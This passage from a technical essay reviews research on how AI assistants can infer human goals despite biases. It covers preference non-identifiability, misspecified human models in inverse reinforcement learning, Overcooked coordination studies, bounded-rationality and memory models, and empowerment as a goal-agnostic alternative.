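An assistant could try to infer the habit and the preference together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Every reward function is compatible with $\pi$, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always output $\pi$. The proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

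Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward, and find that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any:

- The person wants nothing and just follows $\pi$.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ prescribes and always takes the largest immediate reward.
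- The person loses 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ prescribes and always takes the largest immediate loss.

Each program needs only a description of $\pi$ and a few extra lines. A realistic explanation also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally, partly on the grounds that people disagree about which choices are rational.

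Simplicity can't even distinguish a goal from its opposite. For any planner $p$, define a reversed planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R).$$

Somebody who likes tea and is fairly good at getting what they want behaves exactly like somebody who hates tea and is equally good at getting what they don't want. The two descriptions are almost the same length, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer either. Asking the person doesn't settle which is right, because answering is also an action, and the person who hates tea would say they like it.

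People infer each other's preferences and often agree about them, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. This is a good argument for using cognitive models, since they are an attempt to make such assumptions explicit. But because the inference depends on these assumptions, a model can predict everything a person does and still be wrong about what they want.

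### How far off can the inferred goal be?

Every human model will be slightly wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred goal. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that they can cause large ones. When actions can vary continuously, such as the force on a joystick, the paper constructs, for any assumed model and any set of observed actions, a true human policy that is as close to the model as desired but makes the inferred reward badly wrong. This policy differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data, so it is unlikely to describe a real person.

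They also prove a more encouraging result. Write $\theta^*$ for the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ for the person's real policy and $\tilde\pi$ for the assumed one. If both policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, with constant $c$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\big].$$

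The right-hand side averages over the states that the person visits. If $c = 4$ and the average divergence is 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.01, or a typical error of about 0.1. Halving the divergence halves the bound. Log-concavity requires, roughly, that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further doesn't make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this condition fails, even though it seems natural.

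The guarantee can also be very loose. For a person who is more short-sighted than the model assumes, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence in terms of the true and assumed discount factors. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, a true discount factor of 0.90 and an assumed one of 0.95, the bound is 100. If the unknown parameter lies between 0 and 1, its squared error can't exceed 1, so the guarantee is useful only if $c$ is above 200.

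In their experiments, the errors stayed much smaller. Ten people played a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad, and a neural network learned to imitate them. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards that network, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate. This is encouraging for efforts to improve human models, but the test had only one unknown number, and the assumed model could eventually match the source of the data exactly.

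Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate reach a more pessimistic conclusion. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors leave the inferred reward with exactly the right best policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then measure how wrong the reward can become. They criticise Hong and colleagues for comparing reward parameters directly, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders. For an assistant that assumes Boltzmann rationality and has unlimited data, their main results are as follows:

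| Error in the human model | What the assistant can still infer |
|---|---|
| Wrong β | The correct ranking of all policies |
| Wrong probabilities, but the best action is always the likeliest | The correct best policies |
| Slightly wrong discount factor | Possibly an almost unrelated reward |
| Slightly wrong beliefs about what actions do | Possibly an almost unrelated reward |

The tea drinker fails the condition in the second row because their most likely action is to take the coffee. If the habit had led them to coffee on only 40% of mornings, the same assistant would have become steadily more confident that they wanted tea. An assistant that assumes the person always acts optimally, however, tolerates no errors.

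A short calculation explains the surprising result about the discount factor. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to any reward function at each step from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state, doesn't change the behaviour of a person with discount factor $\gamma$, because the additions cancel along every path except for a constant. For someone with a different discount factor $\gamma'$, they leave an extra reward of $(\gamma - \gamma')\Phi(s')$ at each step. If $\gamma$ is 0.95, $\gamma'$ is 0.94, and $\Phi$ is 1,000 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, the extra reward is 10 for every step that ends in the kitchen. Two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour under one discount factor can therefore lead to completely different behaviour under another.

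Few people would find such a reward function plausible, so a sensible prior can remove much of the problem. Skalse and Abate note that if only one kind of event carries any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. The short lists of goals in inverse-planning experiments come close to this. But restricting the list helps only if the true goal is on it. Errors about the person's options can also be catastrophic, as Rachel Freedman and colleagues show in work cited by Skalse and Abate. For example, an assistant that doesn't know the tea tin is empty will take every coffee the person makes as evidence that they prefer coffee to tea.

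### Training with the wrong partner

An assistant that learns by practising with a simulated person can have the same problem. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. A partner's mistakes hurt both players in a cooperative game like this, whereas in a competitive game an opponent's mistakes can only help a player who has prepared for the worst. In one of their examples, an AI chooses a branch of the game where the pair could earn 8, expecting its partner to choose well, but the partner makes a mistake and they earn 1, the lowest possible result.

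Carroll and colleagues trained some agents with copies of themselves, some with a population of other AI agents, and some with a human model, a network that learned to imitate people from about 16 recorded games per kitchen. Sixty people each played with one type of agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than the one trained with itself (p = 0.01) and the one trained with the population (p < 0.01). It was clearly ahead in three kitchens and about level with the better alternative in the other two. In one kitchen, the agent trained with itself used only the top pot, so it stood waiting for a soup while the person filled the bottom one.

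The gap was smaller with real people than with simulated ones, probably because people learned to work around the agent's habits. An explicit planner was more fragile. It worked well when it had the exact model of its simulated partner, but with a model trained on different recordings it could get stuck in loops and do much worse. Inverse planning could have the same problem, since a planner can rely heavily on details of the human model that are wrong.

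Later work suggests that the agents failed partly because they had seen too few situations. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) added to the training data states that an unfamiliar partner might cause, and found that this fixed most of the coordination failures. They concluded that the original game is a poor test of coordination and built a harder version in which seeing every state isn't enough to coordinate well. Carroll and colleagues had considered whether the agents had seen too few situations and thought it unlikely, though they suggested training one agent on many kitchens to check.

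In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in this way, without human data. They trained six partners across thousands of randomly generated kitchens and saved early, middle and late versions of each, so the set included both clumsy and skilled partners. They then trained a new agent to work with all of them and to predict what would happen next. When tested with 73 people in two kitchens it had never seen, this agent scored higher than five alternatives, four of which had trained in those kitchens. It also formed a rough estimate of its partner's skill. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) likewise reports that practising with varied, imperfect partners helps with real ones, based on a study with 40 people.

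A wide range of partners can therefore partly make up for not having an accurate human model. But the study of 73 people did not include an agent trained on human data, so it doesn't show that such data is unnecessary. Human data did help Laidlaw and colleagues' assistants in Minecraft.

These cooks also share a goal that both of them know, whereas in an assistance game the goal is hidden from the assistant. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example in which a person who dislikes onions starts making tomato soup. The agent was trained with many partners who had different habits but all wanted the highest score, and it adds onions anyway, which makes the soup worthless. To help people who want different things, an assistant needs training partners who vary in both habits and preferences, which brings back the problem of covering a vast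 range of goals.

### Modelling the limits themselves

Cognitive scientists try to describe people's mistakes in a way that carries over to new situations. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes a trade-off. The assumption that people are rational can be applied to any task but is often false, while long lists of known biases are more accurate but hard to apply to a new task. Machine learning can find the pattern in people's mistakes if there is enough data. With only 90 choices between pairs of gambles to learn from, psychological models predicted people's decisions better than standard machine learning did. With more than 10,000 choices, a neural network beat every existing psychological theory, but a model that combined several of those theories did equally well and needed far less data.

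Resource rationality is the most promising idea for assistance games. It assumes that people pursue their goals as effectively as they can with limited time, memory and computation. Many apparent biases then follow from a few limits, which an assistant can estimate from behaviour.

One such limit is how far ahead somebody plans. In *Modeling boundedly rational agents with latent inference budgets* (2023), Jacob, Gupta and Andreas treat this as unknown and infer it. The gem puzzle from Alanqary and colleagues, in which a person wastes a key on the first door to the red gem, shows why this could help. Suppose the person wants either the red or the yellow gem and plans either a few steps or many steps ahead, with all four combinations equally likely. Opening the first door has the following probabilities:

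| | Plans a few steps | Plans many steps |
|---|---|---|
| Wants red | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Wants yellow | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An assistant that assumes careful planning gives red a probability of $0.1/0.3$, or 33%. One that considers both kinds of planner gives it $0.9/1.3$, or 69%. It also becomes 77% sure that this person plans only a few steps ahead, which will help it interpret their next mistake. Alanqary and colleagues' model explains the wasted key in a similar way.

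People also forget things. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a person who acts sensibly on a faulty memory. The simulated person has to look at an object in one room and walk to the matching object at one end of a corridor. At every step, each memory of the object disappears with probability θ, which here measures forgetfulness, not the goal. With θ = 0, the person looks once and walks straight to the matching object. With θ = 0.4, they look for longer before leaving. With θ = 0.7, they sometimes turn back to check, and with θ = 1, they guess without looking.

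To estimate θ, the assistant uses two layers of particles. Each outer particle is a possible value of θ and has its own set of inner particles, which represent what the person might currently remember. When the person acts, the assistant updates the simulated memories, works out what somebody with those memories would probably do, and reweights both layers. With 11 outer particles, 50 inner ones, 20 possible states and ten steps, this takes on the order of 110,000 operations, whereas exact inference would take about $4 \times 10^{19}$.

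After 100 steps, the average error in θ was 0.0087 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that could do nothing, remind the person of what they had seen for a small penalty, or tell them where to go for a larger one. It learned to leave people with good memories alone, to give more reminders and directions to moderately forgetful people, and to rely more on directions for people who would forget a reminder immediately.

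The result shows that an assistant can use an explicit model of memory to choose the right kind of help. It doesn't yet show that the model fits real people, because every user was simulated and forgot things exactly as the assistant expected. The assistant also knew where the person needed to go, so it never had to work out whether the person's actions reflected forgetfulness or a different goal.

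Adding that would require more computation. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of 11 levels of forgetfulness before the assistant could start. Including twenty goals and five planning depths would make 1,100 combinations, each of which might need its own policy. A richer model also allows more explanations of the same action. Even with the goal fixed, the assistant could not distinguish θ = 0.4 from θ = 0.6 for a while, because both led to similar behaviour. If the goal is unknown too, somebody who walks back down the corridor may have forgotten what they saw, changed their mind, or wanted something else from the start. Each new limit therefore makes the model more realistic but brings back some of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

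### Helping without guessing the goal

An assistant could avoid these problems by giving the person more control over what happens next, whatever they want. One measure of this control is empowerment, the largest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about the future state:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s).$$

Here $A$ is the person's action or sequence of actions, $S'$ is the state that follows, and $I$ is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is $\log_2 n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of different states the person can reach. Somebody who can get into two rooms has one bit of empowerment. If the assistant unlocks two more rooms, the person has two bits, and the assistant has helped without knowing which room they wanted.

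An empowerment-based assistant doesn't need a list of goals or a belief over $10^{400}$ buildings. Because it never tries to infer the person's preferences, their habits can't mislead it about them. But it must estimate what the person could bring about, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. Vivek Myers and colleagues (2024) therefore use learned representations to estimate how strongly the person's actions influence future states. Their method did better than earlier empowerment methods on simulated benchmarks, and they extended it to Overcooked.

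However, people don't always want more options, and empowerment counts every outcome equally. Suppose somebody who wants tea can reach four rooms, and the assistant has time to unlock one of two doors. One leads to the kitchen and the other to four empty storerooms. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would unlock the storerooms, because that raises the number of reachable rooms to eight, or 3 bits, while unlocking the kitchen raises it to five, or about 2.3 bits.

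Finishing a task is also a problem for an assistant that only maximises empowerment, because it usually removes options. Chopped vegetables could become soup, salad or stew, but making soup rules out the other two, so the assistant would chop the vegetables and not cook them. It also wouldn't lock the biscuits away for someone who wanted to stop themselves eating them.

An assistant that averages over likely goals would handle all three cases, provided that its beliefs were roughly right. Empowerment is therefore most useful early in a task, when the assistant knows little and most ways of helping keep options open. To decide when to stop widening the person's choices and start cooking, the assistant needs some idea of what they want, which again requires a model of the person.
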